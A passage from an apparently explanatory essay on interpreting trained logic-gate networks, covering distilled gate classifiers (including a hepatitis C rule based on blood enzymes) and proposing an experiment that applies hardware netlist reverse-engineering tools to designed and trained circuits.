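| Liver disease | 79.3% | 59.4% | 74.9% |
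| Letters | 97.0% | 72.6% | 75.5% |
| Stroke | 94.9% | 77.3% | 75.4% |

The distilled networks in these rows need between about 2,000 and 28,000 gate operations, while their teachers need 7 to 12 million. Some are small enough to read. One network for detecting hepatitis C uses only four of the 12 available measurements. It classified one patient as diseased by eight outputs to seven, and Suh and Jha traced the eight back to three conditions on blood enzymes: ALP was above about 41 units per litre, AST was below about 55, and GGT was below about 36. This rule is easy to follow, but it is harder to see why it should work, since doctors usually treat high AST and GGT as signs of liver damage. A full explanation would also have to cover the seven outputs for "healthy".

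A distilled network is also poor evidence of how its teacher works, because the student copies the teacher's outputs and may compute them in a completely different way. On the heart data, the student was more accurate than the teacher, so the two cannot be computing the same function.

A more modest approach would be to distil only selected parts of a large model, but nobody seems to have published an attempt. A good candidate would be the circuit for closing quotation marks that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found in a sparse transformer, because its two quotation-mark neurons carry nearly yes-or-no signals. Researchers could train a few gates to reproduce the circuit's output, put them in its place and check whether the model still closes quotations correctly. The addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B would be harder to distil, because their activations rise and fall smoothly with the sum and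 each neuron would need several thresholds.

Converting a whole language model to gates is much less promising. Even if a model with 8 billion weights still worked after every weight was reduced to one bit, the netlist would have about 64 billion gates, at eight gates per weight. Each gate would have an exact function and only two inputs, so causes would be easier to trace than in a dense network. But an analyst would still have to find larger units among the gates and work out what those units represent.

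### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study seems to have run netlist reverse engineering tools on a trained gate network, although a wider search might find one. Karadağ and colleagues survey tools that were built for hardware that somebody designed.

Such a study could separate the effect of using gates from the effect of having a designer. It would need four versions of one function:

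| | Designed | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| **Logic gates** | Synthesise a hardware description | Train a gate network on the function's inputs and outputs |
| **Real-valued neurons** | Compile the same design into weights | Train an ordinary network on the same data |

The function might take two 4-bit numbers and a control bit, and output either their sum or the larger number. Nine input bits give only 512 cases, so researchers could confirm that all four versions are correct on every one. The designed circuit has known internal signals, such as each carry and the result of the comparison. For each signal, researchers could check whether some wire in the trained gate network has the same truth table or its inverse. In the real-valued networks, they could check whether a threshold on some neuron's output divides the 512 cases the same way the signal does.

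If the tools recovered the adder from the designed gates but not from the trained ones, building a network from gates would not be enough to make the tools work. If they succeeded on both gate versions and failed on both real-valued ones, the main obstacle to using them on neural networks would be the real-valued format. Another possibility is that the tools might need both gates and a designer.

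The gate network would have to learn its wiring. In the 2022 design the wiring is random, so if a program grouped gates by their connections, the groups would mostly reflect that randomness. Training could affect the groups only by choosing gates that ignore an input. All the netlists should also go through the same logic simplification, or the trained one would contain many unused gates.

Chance matches also need a control. Of the 256 functions of three inputs, eight are the full-adder carry, with or without inverted inputs. If three-input pieces of a circuit computed functions at random, about 3% would match, or about 30,000 in a circuit with a million such pieces. Real pieces are not uniformly random, so the best comparison would be a network with the same wiring and randomly chosen gates. Only matches beyond the number found in that network would count as evidence that training had produced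 carries.

Earlier work hints at the likely result. Kashtan and Alon's evolved NAND circuits were not modular when the goal stayed fixed, which suggests that gates alone do not produce modules. But real-valued weights do not always hide a simple structure. Given enough training data, Adler and colleagues could use the first-layer weights of an ordinary network to reconstruct a whole formula that ORs together several ANDs. Such a formula would be an easier first test than an adder, because researchers already have a method that can recover it from a trained real-valued network.
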